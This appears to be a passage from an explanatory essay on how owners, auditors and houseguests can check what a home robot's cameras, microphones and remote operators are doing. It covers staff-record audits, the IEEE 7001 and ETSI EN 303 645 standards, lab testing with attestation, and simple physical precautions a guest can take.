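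The best evidence about remote operators is the company's own staff records, which an auditor could compare with sealed logs from a sample of robots. Every operator connection in a robot's log should match a shift in the records, and vice versa. A company could forge both, but it would have to keep the robots' keys and its employees' accounts consistent for years. Such an audit still wouldn't show what people did with the pictures afterwards. For example, no inspection of iRobot's test vacuum cleaners would have revealed that contractors would leak photographs.

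In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems in general. It defines levels of transparency, starting at none, for different groups, including users, the wider public, certifiers and accident investigators. A buyer or regulator can specify a level for each group, and an assessor can then judge whether the system reaches it. The standard usefully treats bystanders as a group with needs of their own. But it is voluntary and mostly concerns whether people can understand what a system does and why. It doesn't set out how to measure whether a robot's camera is off when its light is dark.

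ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for connected consumer devices, requires makers to document a device's external sensing capabilities clearly for the user. If the maker complied, the user could learn that a device has a microphone, but not what the microphone was doing at a particular time. No published standard seems to require a test that compares a home robot's indicators and spoken answers with what its sensors are actually doing.

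A laboratory running such a test could establish the true state by measuring the sensors, storage and network connection directly. It would need to publish which software version it had tested, because a "privacy tested" label without a version number would soon be worthless. Attestation would then let an owner confirm that her robot was running the tested version.

### What a guest can verify without tools

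A guest can check that an opaque lid covers a lens, as long as she knows where all the lenses are. She can also put a wall between herself and the robot. Neither method requires her to trust the maker, the owner or a laboratory.

Sound is much harder to check. Do and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on physical controls that a microphone may still pick up speech through a closed door. The guest can move further away or lower her voice, but she can't tell by looking whether either is enough. A towel over the robot's head would block its cameras if they are all in the head, and perhaps muffle its microphones slightly.

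She has no direct way to check what the robot stores, sends or infers. She could ask the owner to turn off the Wi-Fi. If the robot then stopped working, she would learn that it had been relying on the connection. If it carried on, she would learn very little, because it might have a mobile connection or upload everything when the Wi-Fi came back. The owner could show her the app, but it comes from the same company as the robot, so it would not independently confirm the robot's answer.

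The guest has to trust someone about these claims, but she can choose whom. A recent report from an independent laboratory on the robot's current software is better evidence than the company's promise. An owner who has turned off storage and cancelled the evening's operator session knows more than one who has never opened the settings. If neither such a report nor such an owner is available and the conversation is private, the guest can ask the owner to shut the robot in a distant room. The room should have a lock, since a humanoid may be able to open doors.
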